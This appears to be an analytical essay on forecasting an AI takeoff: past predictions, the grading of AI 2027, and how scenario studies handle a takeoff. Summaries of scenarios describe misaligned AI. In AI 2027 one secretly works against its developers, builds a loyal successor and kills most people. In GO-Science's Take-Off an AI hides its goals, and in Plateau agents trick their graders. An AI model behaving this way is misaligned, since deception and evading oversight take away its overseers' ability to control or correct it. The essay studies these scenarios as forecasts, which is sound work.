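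Tadepalli and Mowshowitz are both suspicious of the reaction to METR's report, for different reasons. Tadepalli thinks people revise their dates more readily in response to alarming evidence than to reassuring evidence. Mowshowitz thinks the new dates are better than the old ones, but that much of the change was overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody slowed AI down and nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028.

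## How earlier predictions have turned out

Nobody can check the forecasts of November 2026 yet, but people have predicted dates for runaway growth and superhuman machines since the 1960s, and some of those dates have passed. Predictions made decades ahead have mostly been too early. Those made in the past five years have been more accurate, with errors in both directions.

### World population and November 13, 2026

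In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a paper called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Its authors, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois, had collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. One formula fitted them with a typical error of about 7 percent:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the population and t is the calendar year. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator shrinks to zero and the population becomes infinite. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population doubles whenever the remaining time halves, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. This is the mathematical singularity with b at 0.5. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the resulting doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months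 by the end of 2025.

The date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that the exact day was a joke, because November 13 was von Foerster's birthday.

Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be different because they communicate, so a larger population can cooperate better and develop better technology, which lets it grow faster. In their equation, the growth rate rises almost exactly in proportion to the population. The growth equation for AI research behaves the same way when λ − β is 1, with software efficiency in place of population.

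| World population | Year reached | Formula's figure for the middle of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1960 | 2.8 billion |
| 4 billion | 1974 | 3.6 billion |
| 5 billion | 1987 | 4.7 billion |
| 6 billion | 1999 | 6.8 billion |
| 7 billion | 2011 | 12 billion |
| 8 billion | 2022 | 42 billion |

At first, population grew faster than the formula predicted. Growth peaked at 2.3 percent in 1963, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, while the formula predicted only about 1.6 percent for that year. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that population was still above the predicted level in 1994. It later fell below that level. By October 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people, according to DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

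The population growth rate departed from the formula long before the total did. To stay on the curve, the rate had to pass 2.3 percent in the mid-1980s and 5 percent in 2007, but it fell after 1963 and was below 1 percent by 2020. Someone who checked only the total would have thought the formula was doing well for more than thirty years, even though the problem was visible in the growth rate by the 1980s. Population doubled only about once in those thirty years, whereas a thousandfold gain in software efficiency would take ten doublings.

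Demographers objected at the time that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, according to a *Science* article excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). That was true, but the curve would not have hit this limit until 2025. Population growth instead fell below the curve because people chose to have fewer children. The 1960 paper had called for something similar. It calculated that the birth rate would have to fall by about half to hold the population steady, but said this would be extraordinarily difficult to arrange, and listed taxes and legislation among the possible means. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, as Shendruk notes.

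An accelerating curve must end somewhere if there is a hard limit, but it may bend decades earlier for a reason nobody could have found in the data. The economist Javier Birchenall, also quoted by Slashdot, draws a lesson about extrapolating from "historically exceptional circumstances". That lesson applies to AI, since estimates of the returns to research come from a few years in which companies added staff and chips at an extraordinary rate. The reason population growth slowed applies less well, because AI companies are spending enormous sums to keep AI progress going, while parents were never trying to keep population growth going.

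### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that people would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. They did not, and his date was too early by at least 26 years, though a forecast of "more probable than not" can fail without having been unreasonable. In December 2026 AI could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but it still did not outdo the cleverest people at every intellectual activity, which his definition requires.

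Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and 2030 is four years away, so that forecast is still open. In the same essay, he predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. A generous reader could say the means existed by then, since the language models of 2023 led to much stronger systems. But nobody could use them to build a superhuman mind at the time, so the prediction looks at least a few years early.

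Vinge's forecast of a singularity between 2005 and 2030 could still come true, but each year without one makes that less likely. Vinge gave no percentages, but suppose he had put a 90 percent chance on those 26 years, spread evenly, and 10 percent on a later date or never. By the end of 2026, 22 of those years have passed without a singularity. The remaining four hold about 14 percentage points, against 10 for a later date or never, so the chance of a singularity by 2030 has fallen to about 58 percent through the passage of time alone. AI progress since 2023 is a good reason to raise that figure again, but Vinge's choice of 2030 is no further reason to raise it.

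Ray Kurzweil's two best-known predictions are also unresolved. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and the singularity to follow in 2045. The 2029 date once seemed extreme, but it is now close to what Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects. The 2045 date does not support a takeoff by 2030. Kurzweil left sixteen years between human-level machines and the singularity, far longer than the takeoffs of a year or two that the AI Futures Project now discusses.

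Kurzweil's medical forecasts have done worse. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he claimed in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty, which does not seem to have happened. In 2024 he said that by 2029 a diligent person would get back a year of life expectancy for every year that passed. It is too early to check that forecast, but it depends on clinical medicine, where trials would slow progress even with very good AI.

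### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made many numerical predictions. In February 2026, two of its authors checked its predictions for 2025 against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They gave each prediction a pace relative to the scenario, so something expected to take six months that took twelve has a pace of 0.5. The quantitative predictions had an overall pace of about 0.65, and most of the qualitative ones were on schedule. In July, a preliminary analysis with more data raised the overall figure to about 0.75.

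The two authors chose the harsher of two averages when grading themselves, although self-grading leaves room for leniency. They averaged over categories of prediction, whereas averaging over individual predictions would have given 0.75 in February, or 0.84 for the median.

| Measure | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
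| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Pace of 1 | 0.66 or 1.04, depending on the curve |
| AI speeding up overall AI progress 1.7 times | About April 2027 | November 2026, on the group's reading of METR |

Some of these differences are due more to how the predictions were graded than to what happened. The time horizon has two grades because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Actual progress was well behind the curve on that graph but slightly ahead of a central trajectory from the model the group had meant to show.

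The grade for how much AI speeds up research had a similar problem. Progress was rated well behind schedule in February, mainly because the scenario's starting estimate had been too high. When the group wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published its trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The AI Futures Project later explained that its estimate of the speedup for late 2025 was about the same as its earlier estimate for early 2025. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said the low grade mostly reflected this revision, not slow growth in the speedup.

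Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on the same aspect of the scenario. Reaching in 19 months what the scenario reaches in 24 is about 1.26 times the scenario's pace, calculated as in the February grading.

Part of the change is probably real, since Anthropic's models improved a great deal between February and November. But the group also had different evidence. In February it was guessing at AI's effect from outside the companies, and in November it had the results of METR's eleven weeks inside one. If the true speed-up was near the low end of METR's range, most or all of the five-month lead could disappear.

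The measures can also advance at different rates for good reasons. The benchmark scores in the grading came from released models, while the speed of research depends on unreleased models and on how well a company uses them. Revenue depends on customers, and a valuation depends on what investors expect. Anthropic could get more research out of a given level of ability than the scenario assumed, so its research could be ahead of the scenario while test scores were behind. The opposite is also possible, and a single overall pace of 0.75 doesn't show which is happening.

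If events keep moving at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, most of the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence would still come before 2030, provided that the takeoff itself works as described. The scenario places this takeoff in 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65 percent of the predicted pace it would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 if they allowed for the slower growth in training computation and staff that they expected in later years. At 75 percent, the same calculation without that allowance gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028.

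### Forecasts that were too slow

The AI Futures Project has also been too cautious. Even its most aggressive forecast in August gave less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration that the group inferred in November. If METR's estimate is right, the miss is serious, because the forecast was less than three months old and concerned a central quantity in the model. The group had already moved its dates for full automation of coding by years, first later and then earlier. It made these revisions in response to evidence, but they suggest that its current dates could easily move by years again.

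Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts erred in the same direction on some points. In 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast of AI through 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. The post's writer, who co-authored *AI 2027*, is otherwise full of praise for the forecast. A separate review, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, also judged the overall pace accurate but found the predictions less accurate for later years.

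Panels of forecasters have made larger errors. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's newer panel also underestimated AI progress in its spring 2026 forecast of the time horizon, though by less.

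Forecasters have overestimated AI on some measures and underestimated it on others. In a survey about 2025 that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, respondents expected the best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified to be 88 percent by the end of the year, but it was 81. The same respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, also has a mixed record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of its major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that openly available models would fade, matters a great deal for who could copy a takeoff but little for when one might start.

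### Using the record to judge a forecast for 2030

The long history of failed doomsday predictions is weak evidence against a takeoff by 2030. Shendruk compiled about 280 dated predictions of the end of the world, going back to the first century, and argues that such dates are better evidence of the fears of their time than of the future. The list could not include a correct prediction, because nobody would have survived to compile it. Most of the predictions also came from religious beliefs, and a takeoff need not end the world. Von Foerster's formula is a much better comparison because it described measured growth and had a plausible mechanism behind it.

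Recent AI forecasts offer some support for early dates. They have often been off by months, or by about a third of the pace of progress, and a Superhuman AI Researcher forecast for late 2027 could still arrive before 2030 with an error of that size. If progress runs at 65 percent of the expected speed, the 13 months from November 2026 become 20, ending in July 2028.

However, accurate short-term forecasts do not settle who is right about the longer term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But it points out that someone can expect the same scores and still have much longer timelines if they believe benchmarks are a poor guide to progress towards human-level AI. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize.

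Nearly all the predictions graded so far are about developments leading up to a takeoff: test results, revenue, chips and the usefulness of agents. The forecast that AI research will keep accelerating once AI does all of it has not been tested, because no company has reached that point. METR's estimate comes closest to an early test, but it covers one company and a single change of pace. A runaway would require the rate of progress itself to keep rising. If Anthropic's progress instead settled at twice its old rate, its scores would still rise quickly, and forecasts of those scores could look good for years, as the population formula did after 1963.

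## What a scenario set in a particular year claims

A scenario set in a particular year can be a forecast, the single path its writers think most likely, a stress test for someone's plans, or a recommendation, and the year means something different in each case. Judging *AI 2027* by whether its dates prove correct treats it as a forecast.

| Kind of scenario | What it claims about its year | What would count against it |
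|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Events have the stated chances of happening by then | Similar forecasts keep missing |
| Most likely path | No other single path is likelier | Another path was likelier on the same evidence |
| Stress test | Events could plausibly go this way | The story is impossible or contradicts itself |
| Recommendation | People should act this way | The plan would fail even if people followed it |

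*AI Scenarios 2030*, from Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes five contrasting futures for officials to test policies against. To allow this, it leaves out any action by the British government, so reading one of the five as a prediction would mean assuming that Britain does nothing about AI. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, recommends comparing strategies across several plausible futures because neither AI experts nor forecasting methods have predicted AI reliably.

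*AI 2027* is harder to classify than the AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lawfare describes as a recommendation. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project wants the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown".

### *AI 2027* and its two endings

The foreword to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* calls the story a best guess and says the goal is predictive accuracy. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the world in AI. By early 2026, its AI agents help it improve its algorithms 50 percent faster than it could alone. China steals its best model early in 2027, and in March OpenBrain automates coding. By June it makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month, but overall progress is only about five times as fast as before because its supply of chips still grows at the normal rate. A superhuman AI researcher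 arrives in August and superintelligence in December.

The story splits in October. OpenBrain's researchers have found signs that their newest AI, Agent-4, is secretly working against them, and a whistleblower has told the *New York Times*. The Chinese project is two months behind. A committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the race ending, they keep using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to it. Governments come to depend on the new AI, and robots build an economy that can run without people. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model, brings in outside researchers and builds AI whose reasoning people can follow. It still reaches superintelligence, after a delay of a few months. The committee ends up with enormous power and uses it fairly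 well.

The team wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. It then asked how humans would be most likely to stay in control from the same starting point. The slowdown ending therefore describes roughly how things would probably go if they went well. The team warns that this ending is not a recommendation, although it thinks slowing down is the better choice. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland added that a single ending might have made the team look more confident than it was.

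Both endings assume a fast takeoff. The authors thought the improvement they spread over 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to about five years. At the slow extreme, a takeoff that began in January 2027 would last until the end of 2031.

### The most likely year and the median year

The year in the title was roughly the authors' mode, the year they thought most likely for AGI. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50 percent chance, were later. For example, a forecaster might give a takeoff the chances below, with less than 8 percent in every later year.

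| Year | Chance of a takeoff that year | Chance by the end of the year | Chance of none so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% | 65% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% | 47% |

The mode is 2027, the year with the highest probability. The median is 2030, the year when the cumulative probability passes 50 percent. The median is later because a takeoff could come decades after 2027 but not much before it. This forecaster could truthfully call 2027 the most likely year and still bet four to one that the takeoff won't happen then.

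Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors wrote in the footnotes to *AI 2027* that the scenario showed "something like our mode", while their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. On launch day, co-author Scott Alexander suggested on Astral Codex Ten that readers think of it as an 80th percentile fast scenario, meaning a 20 percent chance that events would move at least that fast. In the example, 2027 fits both descriptions, though they sound like different claims.

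Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when work on the first draft began in January 2024, but it moved to 2028 two months before publication. Shifting the whole story by a year would have taken a lot of work, so the team kept 2027, which Kokotajlo still considered the single most likely year.

Many readers took the title as a confident prediction. Lifland told AXRP that the name had made people focus on the date more than the team expected, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the team's median. In November 2025 the team added a note about this to the foreword.

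Newspapers then reported that Kokotajlo had delayed the date. In January 2026, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that the Guardian, the Independent and others had compared an old mode with a new median-based estimate. In the example, that mistake would produce an apparent three-year delay even if the forecaster had not changed the forecast. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but the mode moved only to about 2028 or 2029. Some articles also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the group's website had calculated from Lifland's more cautious inputs.

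The newspapers were wrong, but the group admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Few readers will check a footnote to find out what the year in a title means.

### The model behind the date

The group published *AI 2027* with a model of when AI would automate coding. In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of that model. The main target was a curve for METR's time horizon, to which Lifland had given a weight of 45 percent. On this curve, each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the total time for endlessly many doublings is

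4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2029, whether AI in 2025 can handle fifteen-minute tasks or only nanosecond ones. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points. Both matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

Other objections concerned how the group had built and described the model. One version appeared to rely on a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but the code used dates the forecasters had entered themselves. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI progress was 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 percent.

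Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve and agreed that a graph they had shared did not represent the model well. But they defended adjusting the data with their own judgment and still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. The chance of that in Lifland's revised model was about 25 to 40 percent, with medians of 2029 and 2030. His own median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of corrections to the model.

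Lifland's main argument for the accelerating curve is that long tasks have more skills in common than short ones. An AI that can do a 100-year task can already plan and correct its mistakes, so it needs few new skills for a 500-year task, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks may require many. This is a reasonable argument that the trend will speed up at some point, but it is very little help in predicting when. Lifland told AXRP that the difficulty of choosing the curve's shape was one of the method's two biggest limitations.

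titotal was therefore right that the data could not single out 2027, and that the date depended largely on the forecasters' judgment. This does less damage to the scenario than it might seem to, because the model was never the source of the date. Kokotajlo had settled on 2027 before METR published its time horizons, and Lifland says the timelines model mostly explained the team's reasoning after the fact. titotal also examined only the forecast of when AI would automate coding, so the critique leaves open how fast a takeoff would be after that. The group's November 2026 forecast of a SAR in 2027 drew on new evidence, so it does not vindicate the old model.

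The two sides also disagreed about whether a weak model is better than none. titotal offered no alternative model and advised making plans that would work under extreme uncertainty, which amounts to using scenarios as stress tests. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the least bad model available was worth publishing even if it was flawed, since others could criticize and improve it. titotal's advice is enough for precautions worth taking whatever the date. It helps less with choices such as whether to start a ten-year research project, because the project's value depends on how likely a takeoff is before it ends.

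### What detail does to a story's probability

Even if a scenario's year is well chosen, the rest of its story may be wrong. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. At 80 percent a step, it is about 11 percent.

Yet detail often makes a story feel more likely. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. They asked one group of professional forecasters for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though its event could not happen unless the first group's event did too.

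Writers of scenarios can make the same mistake. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* warns that someone who has worked out one future in great detail may overrate its likelihood simply because it has become easy to imagine. A story also gives readers few clues about which parts its writers are sure of, since percentages would interrupt the plot. *AI 2027*, for instance, had to specify particular goals for its misaligned AI. Lifland recalls giving that choice a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 percent, and the exact story cannot be more likely than that.

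The usual reply is that many paths can lead to the same outcome. Suppose an AI could develop any one of five kinds of goal, each with a 15 percent chance, and all five would lead to the "race" ending. That ending would then have a 75 percent chance, although each path to it has only a 15 percent chance. Whatever happens will also include many details that nobody would have thought likely, as Lifland and his interviewer, Daniel Filan, agreed.

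This reply works when a detail is optional. In *AI 2027*, China's theft of the model makes the race tighter, but OpenBrain could have an intelligence explosion without it. The reply doesn't work for a step that every path to a takeoff by 2030 requires, such as developing AI that can do all of AI research. One scenario also isn't enough to show that the other paths together have a high probability.

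Leaving out unlikely events can also make a scenario too uneventful. Lifland gives the example of a drastic event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will never include it. Over three years, the chance of no such event is 0.97³⁶, or about 33 percent, while the chance of exactly one, in a particular month, is about 1 percent. The uneventful scenario is therefore more likely than any scenario with one event in a given month, but there is still about a two-thirds chance that at least one event happens. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* should probably have included more surprises.

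Detail is most useful for exposing hidden assumptions. When the AI Futures Project was writing its next scenario, it wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI automated coding. The team then realized that each country would need technology to verify that the other was complying, and that much of it did not exist, so they added a crash effort to the story at an earlier point to develop it. This gap would have been easy to miss in a list of proposals that just said "agree to a pause." With *AI 2027*, the team tried to write a good ending that would still work if solving alignment took much longer than a few months, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic.

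If nobody can write a plausible story in which a plan succeeds, that is a good reason to doubt the plan. A plausible story does not prove that the plan will work, however, and its writer may skip over the hard parts.

### When a takeoff comes before the story

Anyone who writes about 2035 has to decide, or silently assume, whether a takeoff has already happened. Suppose the writer gives a 60 percent chance to a takeoff before 2035. All of the writer's scenarios for a 2035 without one then have to share the other 40 percent:

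P(scenarios) = P(scenarios | no takeoff) × P(no takeoff) ≤ 1 × 0.4

Adding more scenarios cannot raise this limit of 40 percent, whether or not they overlap. Five that don't overlap would average at most 8 percent each. If they left out a quarter of the possible futures without a takeoff, together they would cover only 30 percent. If scenarios overlap, as GO-Science says its own do, adding up their separate probabilities would count some futures twice.

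The limit falls as the setting moves later. In the mode and median example, stories without a takeoff could cover at most 80 percent of the possibilities at the end of 2027 and at most 47 percent at the end of 2030. The limit also depends on whose probabilities the writer uses. A story set in late 2029 without a software-only singularity would cover less than half of the possibilities under Kokotajlo's November 2026 forecast, but could cover 80 to 90 percent under Ege Erdil's forecast.

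A scenario with a low maximum probability can still be useful as a stress test, since a company may want to prepare for a future that has only a 10 percent chance. Scenarios without probabilities, such as Anthropic's for the economy of 2030, can be useful in the same way. But readers may wrongly conclude that five very different versions of 2035 cover most of what could happen, when the writer's own figures give the five combined less than a 50 percent chance.

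The calculation applies only to scenarios that a takeoff would make impossible. Because AI may spread slowly, a scenario about hospital staffing in 2030 might fit a world with superintelligence, at least for a while. A scenario in which human researchers still run the leading AI companies probably would not.

### Branches, conditions and relative dates

One solution is to include the takeoff as a branch. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five core scenarios built on two questions: whether automated AI research leads to rapid progress or progress levels off, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each scenario has two endings.

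The team began with nine yes-or-no conditions, which give 512 combinations. One condition was whether AI agents could speed up all AI research at least threefold. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the team then discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, the team dropped futures with powerful open models but no large-scale misuse because misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because such futures were unlikely. That is sensible for testing policies, but it means the ten endings do not cover every possibility.

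Where a scenario branches also matters. *AI 2027* splits into two endings after AI has automated AI research, so neither ending shows what happens if the feedback loop fades.

A simpler solution is to state the condition, as in "This is 2035 if no takeoff has happened." This makes the limit on the scenario's probability obvious. The condition should also affect the story, because something must have prevented the takeoff. A writer who leaves out the takeoff without considering why it didn't happen may end up describing the present with more advanced technology. A world in which governments restricted large training runs would differ from one in which investors stopped paying for chips, and both would differ from one in which AI never learned to choose good experiments.

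Writers can also date events from the start of the takeoff instead of by calendar year. If month 0 in *AI 2027* is the automation of coding, a SAR arrives in month 5 and superintelligence in month 9. That sequence could still be useful if AI automated coding in 2029. But the intervals also need ranges. In the AXRP interview, released in August 2026 but recorded some months earlier, Lifland gave a median of two years from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, and a roughly 20 percent chance that it would take ten years or more.

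Subtracting one median date from another is a poor way to find such an interval. At the time of the interview, Lifland's median dates for an Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. For example, suppose an Automated Coder is equally likely to take one, two or six years, and the wait from then until TED-AI is independent and has the same odds. Each wait has a median of two years. The nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, with a median of seven. The median dates are therefore five years apart, although the median wait between the milestones is two years.

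A relative timetable also depends on the year it starts. Lifland expects an early takeoff to be fast, because both would mean that AI needs relatively little additional computing power and algorithmic progress to improve. Lifland also expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow if AI has not automated research by the 2030s. A sequence that takes nine months from 2027 might therefore take years from 2035. The politics would be even harder to move to a later year, because the committee's decision in *AI 2027* depends on a Chinese project that is two months behind, and by 2035 China could be years behind or ahead.

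## How long-range scenarios deal with a possible takeoff

Scenario writers have handled a possible takeoff in five main ways: leaving it out, making it one branch among several, postponing it, ending the story before it, and trying to describe the world afterwards. This choice can matter more than anything else in the story. Of two scenarios published in 2026, one has the world economy a little more than tripling by 2050, while the other has it growing about 200-fold in the 2030s alone.

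### Leaving the takeoff out

In *Beyond Tomorrow*, Lang, Iny and colleagues (2026) at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) offer company leaders four scenarios for the world in 2050. They reviewed about a hundred trends, picked the twenty they thought most important, and combined possible outcomes into consistent futures.

In AI Abundance, a wave of cyberattacks in the early 2030s leads to a strict global treaty on AI, and strong growth follows. In Digital Darwinism, corporations dominate weak governments. In Climate Coalition, extreme weather pushes countries to put resilience before growth. In Battling Blocs, rival groups of countries trade less and arm more.

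| Scenario | World growth per year, 2025–2050 | World economy in 2050, compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Abundance | 5.0% | 3.4 times |
| Digital Darwinism | 4.0% | 2.7 times |
| Climate Coalition | 2.5% | 1.9 times |
| Battling Blocs | 1.8% | 1.6 times |

World growth averaged 3.4 percent a year over a recent 25-year period, and the highest 25-year average on BCG's chart is 4.8 percent, for the period ending in 1975. The fastest scenario exceeds that high by only 0.2 percentage points. The world it describes is also fairly familiar. General-purpose robots arrive in 2041, the average working year is about a quarter shorter, and 74 percent of people aged 25 to 54 still work or look for work, down from 80 percent in 2025.

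Lang and colleagues put the singularity in a separate chapter on shocks, along with a war in space and a pathogen that infects 90 percent of humanity. They define it as the point at which AI exceeds human reasoning and begins to improve itself rapidly without people. They think it could compress centuries of progress into decades. They advise leaders to be aware of such shocks but not to plan for them.

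In its online summary, BCG calls a radical break possible but "not the most likely trajectory" for the next 25 years, and recommends planning for what is probable. This is an odd reason to leave one out of a scenario set, because in the full study Lang and colleagues recommend scenarios as a way to prepare for the possible instead of the probable. They also did not select their four scenarios individually for likelihood, so a takeoff shouldn't have to be likely to be included alongside scenarios such as Battling Blocs.

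The study's appendix gives a better reason when it calls extreme and unlikely events "incompatible with business planning". That may well be true of a takeoff, since a company can do little to prepare for a world it can't picture, but it doesn't affect how probable a takeoff is. Even the expert panel with the most distant dates gave answers in spring 2026 that imply about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. AGI need not lead to a singularity, so BCG could still be right that a radical break is not the most likely course, but calling it a black swan is harder to justify.

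Leaving out a takeoff also makes the range of possible outcomes look narrower than it is. Lang and colleagues call the spread across their scenarios "staggering", but even a late takeoff could make it far wider. If the world economy grew by 3.4 percent a year until 2045 and then by 30 percent a year for five years, it would be about seven times its 2025 size by 2050. That is more than double the figure in AI Abundance and far outside the range of all four scenarios.

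Omissions like this are common. *Global Discontinuity* (2023), a paper in the journal *Sustainability*, suggests four reasons why global scenario studies neglect sudden, lasting change:

- Many scenario writers believe that history moves gradually, or that shocks average out in the long run.
- Scientists are reluctant to speculate.
- Studies tied to policymaking need the agreement of cautious officials from many countries.
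- Mathematical models use equations fitted to the past, which cannot easily represent a change in how the system works.

The paper is mainly about climate and society and mentions AI only briefly. Its examples include the emissions scenarios that the UN's climate panel produced in the early 2000s, which explicitly excluded "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios.

The last reason probably fits BCG best, because its team set many figures by adjusting mainstream forecasts or extrapolating historical data. The need for political agreement fits BCG worst. *Global Discontinuity* pays little attention to business scenarios and acknowledges that they may give more weight to surprises. The four reasons come from the researchers' own experience of scenario work, so they are plausible suggestions more than measured causes. The paper goes too far when it calls continuity arguably the least plausible future.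 American output per person kept growing by about 2 percent a year, on average, through two world wars and the arrival of computers, so a forecast of continuity would have done well on that measure.

Scenarios without a takeoff are still useful for many decisions. A company choosing where to build a factory, or how to staff it as the population ages, may recover its investment before any takeoff. BCG also tells readers that it has excluded a singularity, while many scenario writers exclude one without saying so.

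### Making it one branch

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter (a collapse in funding and interest) to an intelligence explosion. It lists the assumptions behind each one, so readers can see why progress stalls or speeds up.

In the slowest scenario, Plateau, companies run out of high-quality data, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and investors stop paying for larger data centres. As a result, large models no longer improve much. Companies work on making small ones cheaper, Europe gets a chance to catch up, and talk of an AI arms race between the United States and China fades.

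Plateau is the branch about stalled progress, but progress restarts in one of its two endings. In early 2027 the leading company gambles on a training run with five times as much computation as any public model has used. In one ending the new system is only slightly better, AI shares crash, and the industry settles down to making useful products. In the other the gamble succeeds. A rival soon releases an open model with similar abilities, and within months outsiders remove its safeguards and hackers use it.

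Events have already diverged from the first part of Plateau, in which models still make basic mistakes about physics in 2026 and progress has flattened by the end of that year. In reality, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before. Progress could still stall later for the reasons the Centre gives, but the branch would need new dates. One advantage of dating branches is that readers can tell within a year or two if one no longer matches events.

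Britain's GO-Science also devotes one of its five scenarios to a takeoff. In Take-Off, automated AI research sets off rapid self-improvement, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Decades of scientific breakthroughs happen within a few years. A partnership between the American government and the leading companies controls the best systems, while the public gets systems about six months behind. The leading AI already controls critical systems and is hiding its goals. Some people raise concerns, but those in charge dismiss them because of the arms race with China and the AI's skilful deception.

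Yet economic growth in Take-Off reaches only the levels of the post-war boom, when the world economy grew by about 5 percent a year. A lack of time for businesses to adopt these systems could explain this, since the scenario ends in 2030, a year or so after they appear. But GO-Science also writes that adoption is rapid and that physical and regulatory constraints have mostly not been an issue, which makes it hard to see why such a burst of science would produce only the growth of the 1960s. GO-Science expects growth to reach "unprecedented levels" in the following decade, but gives no figure. The caution that *Global Discontinuity* finds in studies made for governments may be part of the explanation.

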